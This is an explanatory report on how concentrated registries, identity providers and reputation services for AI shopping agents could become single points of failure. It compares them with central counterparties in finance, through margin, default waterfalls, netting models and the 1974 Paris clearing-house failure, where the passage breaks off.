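# Systemic risk from centralized trust and identity infrastructure for AI agents

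## Registries, identity providers and reputation services for agents

AI agents that buy, book or negotiate for someone have to show strangers who they are, who sent them and how they have behaved. Technology companies, card networks and standards bodies are building shared services to supply that proof, and many merchants and websites may come to rely on the same few. Such a service could become a single point of failure, or come under the control of someone whose interests differ from its users'. Clearing houses in finance are a comparable case, since they make trading between strangers safer but concentrate risk in themselves by doing so.

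### Agents, credentials and trust services

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended settings, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, describes an agent as software that takes a job given in plain English and carries it out. Unlike a chatbot, an agent deals with third parties. One model can run as many copies at once, each with its own user, memory and tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls each copy an agent instance. A merchant needs to identify the instance because one copy of a model may be working for an honest shopper while another is working for a thief.

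A trust service is anything that others consult before they deal with an agent, including registries, identity providers and reputation services. A registry links an agent's identifier to facts such as its owner, address and public key. An identity provider authenticates an agent or a person and issues credentials that other systems accept, just as people can use a Google account to log in to many websites that Google does not own. A reputation service turns records of past conduct into a score or rating. The operator of a trust service runs it and sets its rules, and a relying party is any merchant, website, company or other agent that acts on the result. One company can fill several of these roles.

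A credential is a signed statement about an agent, such as a certificate or an access token. The operator signs it with a signing key, a secret number with a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the statement since, but they can't feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. Someone who steals an operator's signing key can therefore forge credentials that pass every check. Agents also have their own private keys for signing requests, and a thief who takes one of those can impersonate only that agent.

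Credentials carry an expiry date. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before that date, for instance after a theft, and it works only if relying parties learn of it. A relying party that cannot check whether a credential has been revoked must either let requests through (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed).

Websites already have some ways of recognising visitors, but none reliably identifies AI agents. The traditional clues are the visitor's IP address and the "user agent" field, in which software names itself. Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post from the network company Cloudflare, that software can fake both. Chan and colleagues add that IP addresses change and that several users may share one.

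Login tokens fall short for a different reason. OAuth, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, lets a user give software limited access to an account, and the service can then trace what the software does to that account. But each token belongs to one service, so two merchants cheated by the same agent cannot tell from their tokens that it was the same one. A token also does not link a sub-agent, which an agent may create to handle part of a task, to its parent. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues also found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other. More than a year later, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the standards in *AI Identity* and found that OAuth still handles chains of delegation badly, though it works well when a person delegates authority directly to one agent.

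### One purchase, step by step

Experian, a credit and identity-data company, illustrates its service with a shopper who asks an agent to find a noise-cancelling headset. The sequence below follows that purchase through the published designs of Experian, Cloudflare and the card networks Visa and Mastercard. Experian (2026) presents its service as one layer of a system that also includes Visa's and Cloudflare's. But the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) noted that when Experian launched its service, it named no merchant or AI platform using the combined system.

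Before an agent starts shopping, its developer registers it with a card network, and the agent's public key goes into a directory at a known web address. Mastercard verifies each agent before allowing it to transact on the network, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025).

The shopper also enrols. Experian checks the shopper's identity and links the person, their device and the agent, a step it calls Human to Agent Binding. Chan and colleagues use the general term identity binding for authenticating the legal identity of a person or corporation and then linking it to an agent or its actions.

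Once the agent has chosen a headset, it sends signed requests to the merchant's site. The signature covers the site's address and the page, and comes with a creation time, an expiry time and the identifier of the agent's key. It also includes a nonce, a string the agent uses only once, so that a thief who copies the request cannot send it again. A tag marks the request as browsing or paying. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature is valid for one hour.

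The request does not go straight to the shop. Many merchants put a content delivery network in front of their sites, a company such as Cloudflare or Fastly whose servers sit close to users and filter traffic, and engineers call that outer layer the network edge. Cloudflare runs seven checks there:

1. It confirms that the signature fields are present.
2. It reads the key's identifier and finds the public key, fetching it from the card network's directory if it has no stored copy.
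3. It confirms that the current time falls between the creation and expiry times.
4. It looks for the nonce among those it has seen recently.
5. It confirms that the tag is one the protocol allows.
6. It rebuilds the exact text that the agent signed.
7. It verifies the signature against that text with the public key.

None of the seven is a separate revocation check. If a card network removes an agent from its directory, a validator that already holds the key would presumably keep accepting the agent until it refreshed its copy. Lohe and Allen do not give a refresh interval.

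A valid signature proves which key signed a request, but not whether someone has hijacked the agent since enrolment. Experian's Agent Registry should help detect this by keeping a score for each agent that changes with its behaviour. An agent that departs from the patterns associated with its human could lose standing before the purchase completes. Experian also issues an Agent Trust Token at the moment of the transaction, which combines identity, consent and an estimate of fraud risk. Since October 2026, its partner DataDome, a bot-detection firm, has monitored the rest of the visit. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome's claim that it can determine each session's intent in under two milliseconds, a figure that nobody had audited.

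Merchants formally decide which agents to admit. Experian's product page *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce* suggests that they approve agents with a good record and challenge or block those they cannot verify. Cloudflare said in 2025 that it would offer a ready-made rule that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. If a merchant turns on such a rule, a listing in the card network's directory determines whether an agent gets in.

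An agent in Mastercard's scheme pays by typing a one-off code into the ordinary card fields of the checkout form. The card network and the shopper's bank then approve or refuse the payment as they would any other. Mastercard's framework can also send the merchant the contents of the cart, the spending limit and how long the shopper's permission lasts, which the merchant keeps as evidence in case of a dispute. Loosemore proposes also sending the shopper a receipt, so that they can see what the agent did and challenge it.

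Some steps depend much more than others on an operator being reachable at that moment. The right-hand column of the table is partly inferred from the published designs.

| Step | Who has to answer live | What could happen offline |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling the agent | Visa or Mastercard, once per agent | Nothing |
| Binding it to a person or company | Experian, once per person, device and agent | Later checks, if the relying party holds a signed proof of the link |
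| Signing the request | Nobody | Everything, with the agent's own key |
| Check at the edge | The key directory, only if the validator has no stored copy of the key | Time, nonce, tag and signature |
| Score and token | Experian, at each transaction | Use of an older score, which may be out of date |
| Decision and payment | The card network and the shopper's bank, for the payment | The merchant's own limits on amounts and goods |
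| Record | Nobody | Everything, if each party keeps its own copy |

A validator that fetched a key last week can verify a signed request today even if the key directory is offline. But a reputation score that changes with behaviour is of little use once it is out of date, so a merchant that relies on Experian for such scores needs its service to be running at every sale.

### Who runs the services in late 2026

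Large employers mostly encounter agent identity through the directories that already hold their staff accounts. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registries and describes Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as a managed enterprise directory that covers an agent's account from creation to removal and applies the employer's access rules to it. Microsoft runs the software as a cloud service, while each customer's administrators decide which agents get accounts and what those accounts can open. Okta, an independent identity provider, sells Okta for AI Agents to similar buyers, and it likewise runs the service while the customer sets the rules. Both products are mainly for agents that work for an organisation, but they also affect outsiders because other companies' systems accept logins from these providers.

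The card networks are focusing on consumer purchases. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's 2025 proposal for signing automated web traffic, which uses an existing internet standard for signed web requests. American Express plans to use Web Bot Auth too. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* is addressed to merchants who want to recognise "Visa-approved" agents. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, merchants or their content delivery networks validate signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Mastercard keeps its own directory. Each network admits agents on its own terms, and critics of central registries argue that whoever can admit an agent can also disable it.

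Separate agent directories can still depend on the same provider. A merchant that accepts both Visa and Mastercard agents can send every signature through Cloudflare, which by Experian's account powers and protects about 20% of the world's internet traffic. Visa continued to expand its own agent services in November 2026. It released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, which uses payment credentials to verify the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). It also opened its preparation programme for agent purchases in Europe to merchants and payment firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026).

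Experian combines all three services by verifying the person, listing the agent and scoring the agent's conduct. The company launched Agent Trust on April 30, 2026 with Visa, Cloudflare and Skyfire, a start-up that handles identity and payments for agents. Fastly joined on July 24, so a merchant using Fastly could have agents checked before they reach its servers. Experian's product page now also lists Akamai and J.P. Morgan Payments as partners. The launch announcement included no formula or error rate for the score and described no way for an agent's owner to contest a bad one. ERC-8004, a proposed standard on the Ethereum blockchain, would instead publish feedback about agents on a public ledger.

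It is hard to establish how much of this is running. PPC Land (2026) reported in July that Experian had announced the Fastly partnership without a price, a general availability date, a launch customer or a technical specification, and Rijo found the same omissions when DataDome joined in October. Without a specification, an outsider cannot tell whether a merchant could verify a trust token alone or would have to ask Experian each time.

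Agent Name Service (ANS) spreads control more widely but is less finished. It ties an agent's identity to an internet domain name, so the company that owns example.com might name an agent payments.example.com, with a version number in front. In the design described in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a registration authority verifies that the applicant controls the domain, using the same automated procedure that websites use to get security certificates, and then issues two certificates for the agent. A transparency log records registrations so that others can look for unauthorised changes. The project also supplies an offline verifier, which lets a relying party check a registration's receipt without contacting the operator.

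The Agent Name Service (ANS) became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, on November 10, 2026. A technical steering committee governs its seven specification documents, and eleven organisations support the project. The documents are still drafts, according to the project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. As the site also explains, ANS only establishes who an agent is, and each application decides what to let it do.

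The committee controls the text of the standard but not necessarily each registration, because an agent's name depends on whoever runs the registration authority and on the company that manages the domain. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, argues that the internet already has the blueprint for trusted agents. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS. GoDaddy would gain if every agent needed a domain, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes several competing proposals of this type and raises the same concern about the domain industry's stake in them.

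The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) offers a way to prove which company an agent acts for. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up the non-profit in 2014 to oversee a worldwide system of 20-character codes for firms. GLEIF's verifiable identifier, the vLEI, turns a firm's code into a signed credential that the firm can present online. GLEIF is at the root of the scheme and qualifies the organisations that issue the credentials. A committee of public regulators oversees GLEIF, which gives the scheme more public oversight than the card networks' directories or Experian's. The vLEI identifies companies and the people who act for them, and its extension to agents is still in progress. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) counts GLEIF among the organisations now building verifiable trust for agents, alongside the FIDO Alliance,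 the industry group behind passkeys.

Some designs rely much less on a central operator. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, has a central registry, but the programs that use the registry copy its entries and serve their users from the copies. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent can publish its description at a fixed address on its own site, so the protocol doesn't require a central list. Singh and colleagues also cover distributed and federated directories, in which many operators each hold part of the directory.

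### How much use they get

None of these services appears to have a published market share as of early December 2026, whether measured by agents enrolled, merchants connected or requests checked. The closest figure is Cloudflare's 20%, which measures internet traffic in general. It indicates how many sites might come to share a validator if agents sign their requests and merchants turn the checks on.

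Indirect evidence suggests that adoption of these services is at an early stage. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that on its October 2026 earnings call, Visa saw promise in purchases between businesses, while agent transactions overall remained few. PPC Land cites a May 2026 scan of more than 3 million websites that found 26 using Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for letting agents buy from shops. The protocol is not a trust service, so the scan measures the potential market for trust services rather than their adoption.

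Most of the larger figures in circulation measure something other than purchases completed by agents. Salesforce estimated that agents influenced $262 billion of holiday sales in 2025, but influencing a sale is a much looser standard than completing a purchase. Cloudflare found that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in a week of June 2026, a figure that includes both shopping agents and crawlers that collect text for training models. Loosemore notes that visits to US shops from links in AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and that most of those visitors were people doing research.

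Inside companies, the problem is more weak identity than concentrated identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are software passwords that several programs use at once. When an agent on a shared key deletes a database, the log shows only that someone with the key did it. A company in that position would benefit considerably from a proper directory of agents, and for now it has little exposure to a directory failure.

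Many agents may never carry a credential. An agent that works inside the user's own browser or phone can look exactly like the user to a website because it has the same login and device. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for a large number that cannot be told apart from people. In the second case, trust services would cover only the agents that volunteer or have to use them, so a failure would affect fewer transactions.

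### The case for sharing them

The main reason for merchants to share a registry, despite the risks of depending on one service, is that vetting agents individually would duplicate a great deal of work. If, hypothetically, 500 developers offered shopping agents and 1,000 merchants wanted to sell to them, separate vetting could require up to 500,000 checks. With one shared registry, each developer would enrol once and each merchant would connect once, for a total of 1,500 steps. The saving matters most to small shops, which can't afford a team to investigate software from unfamiliar companies. Under Mastercard's design, these shops need no new code because the content delivery network verifies the agents.

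Operators advertise these services as a way to prevent fraud. Without some link to a real person or company, one fraudster can pose as thousands of customers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues describe a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them. The scheme would have been much harder to run if each account had required a different verified person. Operators have not published measurements of fraud by agents before and after a registry came into use, so the case for registries so far rests on reasoning about how they work. Experian estimates that its existing products help clients avoid $15 billion to $19 billion of fraud losses a year, but Agent Trust is too new to account for that figure.

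Shared identifiers also make harm traceable. Chan and colleagues compare them to car licence plates, which let a victim report a vehicle without knowing its driver. An agent might split a harmful task among sub-agents, or cheat several sites a little at a time, so that no single site would have enough evidence to act. A common identifier lets investigators connect these actions and lets services block that agent without blocking all the others. It can also help show that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular person, which a court would need to know.

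All of this can work without making every shopper's name public. An intermediary could hold the shopper's identity and release it only when, say, a court demands it, as internet providers already do with their subscribers' details. This would keep the shopper's identity from the merchant, but it would also create one more institution that holds a large amount of private data. Chan and colleagues warn that such data can leak, and that the loss of anonymity can deter whistleblowers.

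Relying on a registry saves effort only if its operator does the checking that merchants have stopped doing. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies and, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite, often did no checks. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because site owners with the most to hide had the most reason to get certified. Honest checks at enrolment also have limits, because an agent that is later hijacked keeps its valid credential. Loosemore proposes that merchants keep their own spending caps and require fresh confirmations, whatever the registry shows.

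Chan and colleagues point out that a shared identifier is useful only to the extent that other parties recognise it. Developers will want the credential that most merchants accept, and merchants will ask for the one that most agents carry, which favours whichever service is already largest. No service dominates yet. In July 2026, PPC Land observed that none of the competing schemes settles which registry a merchant should trust when two agents present rival credentials.

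## How a central counterparty concentrates risk, and how far the comparison holds

Merchants share a registry so that they don't each have to investigate every agent. Financial firms use a central counterparty (CCP) for a similar reason. Without one, a bank that trades with hundreds of firms has to judge whether each will still be solvent when a payment falls due in five years. If the trades go through a CCP, the bank has to judge only the CCP, but every other firm in the market then depends on the same institution.

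### One contract becomes two

Suppose an airline agrees in January to buy fuel in December at $800 a tonne. By autumn the market price is $1,000, so the contract is worth $200 a tonne to the airline. If the seller then goes bankrupt, the airline has to pay the market price and loses the $200.

When the two sides clear their contract, the CCP replaces it with two. It sells fuel to the airline at $800 and buys the same amount from the seller at $800, and the airline and the seller no longer have any claim on each other. The CCP makes and loses nothing when the price moves, because its two contracts offset each other (Heilbron and Schwartz, 2026, *Central Counterparty Management of Liquid and Prefunded Resources*). It is in danger only when one side defaults, since it must still honor its contract with the other. If the seller defaulted here, the CCP would have to buy fuel at $1,000 and deliver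 it to the airline for $800.

A CCP deals directly only with its clearing members, which it screens and monitors. A client such as an airline normally trades through a member that guarantees its payments. The CCP may know little about the client and accepts it mainly because of that guarantee.

The CCP can also cancel debts that run in a circle. Say firm A owes firm B $100 million, B owes firm C $90 million and C owes A $80 million, all on the same kind of contract. The claims add up to $270 million. If A collapses, B could lose $100 million and then be unable to pay C. With a CCP in the middle, each firm has a single balance. A owes the CCP $20 million, and the CCP owes B and C $10 million each. The claims total $40 million, and A's collapse would leave the CCP $20 million short before it used any collateral.

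This cancelling of offsetting debts is called netting, and it does not require a guarantor. Private services already help dealers cancel circular trades, and *TradeMech* (2026) proposes a mechanism that would net trades as fully as possible while leaving each firm exposed to its original counterparties. A CCP both nets trades and guarantees them, and the guarantee puts it at risk.

### Margin

CCPs protect themselves mainly by collecting two kinds of margin. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) describes initial margin as collateral that the CCP holds from the time of the trade and that should cover a significant price movement. Members whose positions have lost value also pay variation margin, often daily, which the CCP passes to members whose positions have gained, so no member can build up a year of unpaid losses.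 If fuel rises from $800 to $820 a tonne in a day, the seller's side pays $20 a tonne and the buyer's side receives it.

Initial margin is there for the days after a member stops paying. The CCP has inherited the member's positions and needs time to sell them, auction them to other members or buy offsetting ones. Heilbron and Schwartz express the loss it should prepare for, per unit of the defaulter's position, as

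σ × √τ × z + λ

where σ is the typical daily price movement (its standard deviation), τ is the number of days the CCP needs, z depends on how cautious it wants to be, and λ is the extra cost of pushing a large position onto the market. If fuel typically moves by $10 a day, the CCP needs four days and it wants to cover 99% of cases, the first part comes to 10 × 2 × 2.33, or about $47 a tonne. The λ term grows with the size of the position, so one very large member is more dangerous than several small ones holding the same total.

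Margin calls are themselves a burden on members, because they rise when markets are already in trouble. Variation margin requirements at UK CCPs rose 149% in April 2025, after the US announced new trade policies, according to a letter from the governor of the Bank of England to the Chancellor. Members were able to pay the higher margin.

### Who pays when a member fails

If the defaulter's margin is too small, a CCP draws on other resources in a fixed order, called the default waterfall. Here is how a loss of 100 would run through an invented CCP:

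| Source of money, in order | Pays | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's initial margin | 60 | 40 |
| The defaulter's contribution to the default fund | 10 | 30 |
| The CCP's own capital | 5 | 25 |
| Other members' contributions to the fund | 20 | 5 |
| Loss allocation, such as further calls on members | 5 | 0 |

The defaulter covers 70, the CCP's owners lose 5 and the members who did not default lose 25. They may recover some of it from the defaulter's estate, but a bankruptcy can take months or years. The CCP already holds the money in the first four rows. The last row depends on members paying when asked, and Heilbron and Schwartz warn that a crisis severe enough to exhaust the fund may also have left the surviving members short of money. The CCP could also cancel contracts, leaving the firms on the other side without the protection they had bought.

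Within hours of a default, the CCP may have to pay the variation margin the defaulter owed, days before it has sold the defaulter's positions and learned what it has lost. It can therefore run out of cash even if it has enough capital to cover the loss. A bank credit line can help with the cash but can't absorb the loss, because the CCP has to repay it.

Regulators size these resources by how many simultaneous member failures a CCP must survive. "Cover 1" means that it must survive the failure of the member that would cost it most in extreme but plausible market conditions, and "cover 2" means the two members whose failure would cost it most. New Zealand's rules, which RegAlert reproduces, require cover 1 for simple CCPs that matter in a single country, and cover 2 for CCPs that clear complex products or are systemically important in several countries. The rules count a member and its affiliates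 as one member.

In the table, the loss beyond initial margin is 40 and the CCP holds 35 to cover it. If its regulator considered the price move plausible, the CCP would fail to meet even cover 1. If the next-costliest member's default would add 25 to the loss, cover 2 would require 65. Neither rule requires a CCP to hold money against price moves that its regulator considers too extreme to be plausible.

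The CCP's own 5 is called skin in the game. Heilbron and Schwartz leave it out of their calculations because it is relatively small and mainly gives managers a reason to be careful. A CCP that sets margins too low will lose its own money before it uses other members' contributions. That incentive weakens if the fund grows faster than the stake. Walker (2026) reports in *Euronext, Ice Europe default funds reach new peaks* that this happened at two European clearing houses in the second quarter of 2026, when members' contributions surged. The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) opened a consultation that included a second layer of the CCPs' own capital. *BoE's second SITG proposal could lead to $333m additional CCP capital* puts the cost to the major UK clearing houses at almost $333 million.

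### Why governments required clearing

Before 2008, most derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a price, an interest rate or a borrower's solvency) were traded over the counter, meaning privately between two firms. The American insurer AIG used them to sell protection against borrowers defaulting. By mid-2008 it had $446 billion of this exposure, largely without hedges or collateral, according to Money and Banking's *Making Markets Safe*. Each customer could see its own contract, but nobody could see the total. When AIG could not meet its margin calls, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion.

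In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that all standardised over-the-counter derivatives should be cleared through CCPs by the end of 2012. According to Pirrong, an economist at the University of Houston, the decision rested partly on the beliefs that CCPs would reduce exposures through netting and require adequate collateral. The policy changed the market quickly. Money and Banking cites an industry estimate that the cleared share of interest rate derivatives rose from 16% in 2007 to 69% in 2014.

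AIG is a weaker argument for the policy than it looks. Money and Banking argues that a CCP would surely have demanded collateral that AIG did not have, but a CCP would have done so only on contracts it was willing to clear. The finance professor Darrell Duffie told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2009) that most of AIG's swaps were not standard, so no clearing house would have taken them even if one had existed. He added that most information about default swaps stays confidential even after clearing.

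### When clearing one market increases exposure

Duffie was then working on a less obvious objection, that moving only some contracts to a CCP can increase exposures. Two firms that trade many kinds of derivatives can already net them against each other. Suppose A owes B $100 million on interest rate contracts and B owes A $100 million on currency contracts. If either fails, the debts cancel and nobody loses anything. Moving only the interest rate contracts to a CCP replaces a net exposure of zero with three exposures of $100 million each: A owes the CCP, the CCP owes B, and B still owes A on the currency contracts.

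Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when this loss outweighs the gain from netting across firms. In the simplest version of their model, N dealers all trade with one another in K classes of derivatives. The amount one dealer owes another in each class is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

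The sum of K such amounts has a standard deviation of σ√K, and a dealer is exposed only when the sum is in its favour. For a normal distribution, the average exposure is then the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times it. Without clearing, a dealer has N − 1 such relationships, so its expected exposure is

(N − 1) × √K × σ/√(2π).

If a CCP takes over one class, the dealer nets the other K − 1 classes with each partner as before and nets the cleared class across all its partners at once. Its expected exposure becomes

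[(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)] × σ/√(2π).

The second figure is smaller than the first only if √K − √(K − 1) is greater than 1/√(N − 1), which simplifies to

K < N²/(4(N − 1)).

With 12 dealers, the right-hand side is 144/44, or about 3.3. If they trade three classes, clearing one of them lowers each dealer's expected exposure by about 1%, from 19.05 to 18.87 in units of σ/√(2π). If they trade four classes, clearing one raises exposure by nearly 2%, from 22.00 to 22.37. With ten classes, clearing one would reduce exposure only if there were at least 39 dealers.

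The condition depends heavily on the classes being equally risky. Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, allowed riskiness to differ between classes and exposures to be correlated across them, and concluded that under realistic assumptions clearing reduces exposures between dealers. In the example, if the cleared class is three times as volatile as the other three, moving it to the CCP cuts each dealer's exposure by about 24%, because the other classes could offset little of its risk. Real markets are similarly lopsided, with interest rate contracts making up about three-quarters of outstanding over-the-counter derivatives when Money and Banking looked at them.

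The effect of clearing also depends on the shape of the trading network. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the model to other networks and concludes that when a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class raises both the average exposure and its variance. In some intermediate cases the average rises while the variance falls, so a firm that mainly fears a very bad outcome might still prefer to clear. Cont and Kokholm's assumptions seem closer to the market the G20 set out to reform, but central clearing does not always bring netting gains.

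### Whether risk falls or moves

The best evidence for clearing comes from members that have failed. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, CCPs settled its cleared contracts in a relatively orderly way, according to Heilbron and Schwartz. Money and Banking compares two hedge funds. Long-Term Capital Management had thousands of private swaps, and in 1998 financiers rushed to prevent its bankruptcy because they feared a wider crisis. Amaranth traded futures on an exchange with central clearing, lost about $6 billion of its $9 billion in 2006 and went out of business with little disruption. But the funds held different trades in different years, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of clearing.

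The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) modelled a market shock that Bank staff rated a 1-in-3,500 event, with UK shares falling 16% in two days. It also assumed that, at each clearing service, the two members whose default would cause the largest losses failed at once. No service ran out of money. The worst affected, ICE Clear Europe's futures and options service, used 19% of its default fund. Bank staff then tested about 1,000 of the most severe scenarios from a set of 50,000, and fewer than ten exhausted the prefunded resources at any UK CCP.

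In *Don't fear the clearer*, Lipton, a financial engineer, argues that the tail risks of clearing "are often overstated". He simulated payments and defaults across the whole network of CCPs and their members, including how one default can make markets more volatile and so cause another. For a bank with $300 billion of equity, losses from other members' defaults came to about $60 million over a year at the 99% confidence level, and extra demands for initial margin to about $900 million. Neither would threaten such a bank, for which clearing is a small part of the business, but smaller clearing members could be wiped out, particularly if a very large member failed.

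These results support the case that CCPs can handle the failure of a large member, but they leave two gaps. Lipton found margin calls to be a much bigger drain than default losses, yet the Bank's 2025 exercise used a questionnaire rather than a full test to assess whether CCPs could find enough cash in time. The Bank also drew its scenarios from a distribution fitted to past market movements, which is reasonable but may understate a new kind of crisis.

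The opposing view is that clearing makes ordinary failures less harmful but creates the risk of a rarer, larger one. Bignon and Vuillemey, who studied the failure of a Paris clearing house in 1974, write on VoxEU that CCPs are becoming "too important to fail". They note that LCH in London has interest rate swaps with a face value of several hundred trillion dollars on its books at any time, though the most anyone could lose on them is far smaller. CCPs often have little capital compared with their largest potential obligations. Research that Heilbron and Schwartz review suggests that sharing losses may contain small shocks but spread large ones further, because a loss that exhausts the fund reaches every member at the same time.

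A CCP also needs help from its surviving members just when they are under the most pressure. In November 2025, 38 CCPs rehearsed the failure of a member they all shared. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026) reports that the CCPs could carry out their procedures, but that firms belonging to several CCPs struggled to meet all their duties at once. Several CCPs wanted to borrow the same experienced traders. Most CCPs ran the drill at live market prices, which would probably be much worse in a real default. Lipton adds that CCPs keep cash at some of the banks whose failure they insure against, and rely on credit lines from them.

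Both sides can be right because they are mostly describing different events. Clearing probably lowers the risk that one firm's failure brings down others, as long as losses stay within the range that CCPs and supervisors plan for. Beyond that range, many firms are exposed to the same failure. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how unlikely that larger failure is and how well authorities can deal with it.

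### What trust services have in common with CCPs

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of clearing houses and agent trust services. The similarities and differences described here are therefore inferences from how clearing works and from the services' published designs.

A central counterparty (CCP) and an agent registry both replace many separate relationships with connections to one hub. Twenty firms can form 190 pairs, but they need only 20 connections to a CCP. A registry saves developers and merchants work in the same way. But a CCP also becomes a party to every contract it clears, so its failure would put thousands of existing contracts in doubt, some with decades to run. A registry is never the buyer or the seller. If it goes offline, a headset that an agent bought yesterday still belongs to the shopper, and the damage falls mainly on future purchases.

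Users of a CCP and users of a card network's agent directory both depend on checks they can't see. A clearing member doesn't know what risks the other members are taking, and relies on the CCP to have collected enough collateral from them. A merchant that admits every agent in the directory relies on the card network's vetting. One careless decision by the operator affects all of its users. As with clearing members, the harm would depend on the user's size. A large retailer could absorb a week of fraudulent orders that would ruin a small shop.

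Even where competitors exist, few can take over in an emergency. In the 2025 rehearsal, participants found it hard to move clients from the failed clearing member to healthy ones because the receiving firms could not complete identity and anti-money-laundering checks in time. Agents would probably face the same obstacle if their registry failed. Another registry might be willing to list them, but it would have to vet thousands of developers at once or lower its standards.

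Users also have reasons to choose the largest service. In clearing, a firm that has bought a contract at one CCP and sold the same contract at another must post margin at both, whereas the positions would cancel at a single CCP. Agents gain wider recognition from a larger provider. This pull towards one provider is likely to be weaker than in clearing because an agent can hold credentials from both Visa and Mastercard, and holding one does not make the other more expensive. Competition between registries may therefore last longer than competition between CCPs, at least while enrolment stays cheap.

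### Where the comparison breaks down

A CCP guarantees its members' trades, and it uses margin, a default fund and its own capital to pay what a failed member owes. Operators of online identity and certificate services, by contrast, commonly cap or exclude their liability in their terms of use. If a fraudulent agent uses a forged credential to cause a loss, there is no margin or default fund to cover it, and the operator may owe nothing. The loss then falls on whoever trusted the credential. Card purchases are a partial exception because the card networks' rules already determine whether the shop or the bank bears a fraudulent charge. Those rules would not help a clinic that released a patient's records to an impostor's agent.

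A trust service is harder to bankrupt because it gives no guarantee, so one user's fraud doesn't leave the operator with a debt. The lack of a guarantee also removes the incentive to vet carefully that a central counterparty should get from putting its own capital at risk. An operator that vets agents badly may eventually lose customers, but it doesn't automatically lose money before its customers do.

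Another difference is that a trust service can prepare for an outage far more cheaply than a CCP can prepare for a large default. When a default fund covers a loss, members have to refill it, possibly during a crisis. A signed list of agents and their public keys can sit on thousands of servers at almost no cost, and checking a copy does not use it up. Copies help less with live reputation scores and news of revoked credentials. Copying the signing key adds risk, because each extra copy could be stolen.

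The causes of failure also differ. Members of a CCP tend to default when prices move sharply, so its losses arrive when others are losing money too. A faulty software update at an identity provider is not especially likely to coincide with a recession, so merchants would usually be able to cope. An attacker, however, might well wait for the busiest shopping week of the year. Trust services also have no record comparable to a century of prices from which to estimate a 1-in-3,500 event. A supervisor could ask an operator to survive the loss of its two largest data centres, as a rough equivalent of cover 2, but could not put a comparable figure on the chance that someone will steal the operator's signing key.

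The most worrying difference is that a stolen signing key can go unnoticed for much longer than a missed margin payment. A CCP knows how much each member owes and when, so it notices a missed payment within a day and often within hours, though it may still hesitate to act, as the one in Paris did in 1974. When a thief forges a credential with a stolen signing key, the merchant sees a valid signature, and the operator may see nothing because merchants can check signatures without contacting it. The first sign might be a customer disputing a purchase weeks later. The operator would then have to work out which of the credentials accepted since the theft were real, while honest agents were still using theirs to shop.

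## Three clearing houses that failed

A CCP that notices a missed payment still has to decide what to do about it. In 1974 the Paris clearing house waited a week, then turned down an offer that would have saved it, and never reopened. *CCP failures* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, lists only two other failures in the fifty years to 2018, in Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong.

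### Paris, 1974

The Caisse de Liquidation des Affaires en Marchandises cleared every trade on the Paris Commodity Exchange, where sugar was the largest market. It was a listed company with 35 brokers as members. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) reconstructs its final year from French archives, including the accounts of the broker whose default caused it to fail.

Between November 1973 and November 1974 the price of sugar rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a tonne, and small investors rushed into the market. Almost all of them were "long", meaning they had agreed to buy sugar later at a fixed price and would lose money if the market fell. Many came through a broker called Nataf, which was unusually good at finding customers by telephone and had about 600 clients. Its share of the Caisse's open positions rose from 9% in January 1974 to 20% in April, 32% in October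 and 56% when it failed. More than 90% of the clients who still had positions at the end had bought in October or November, when the price was near its peak.

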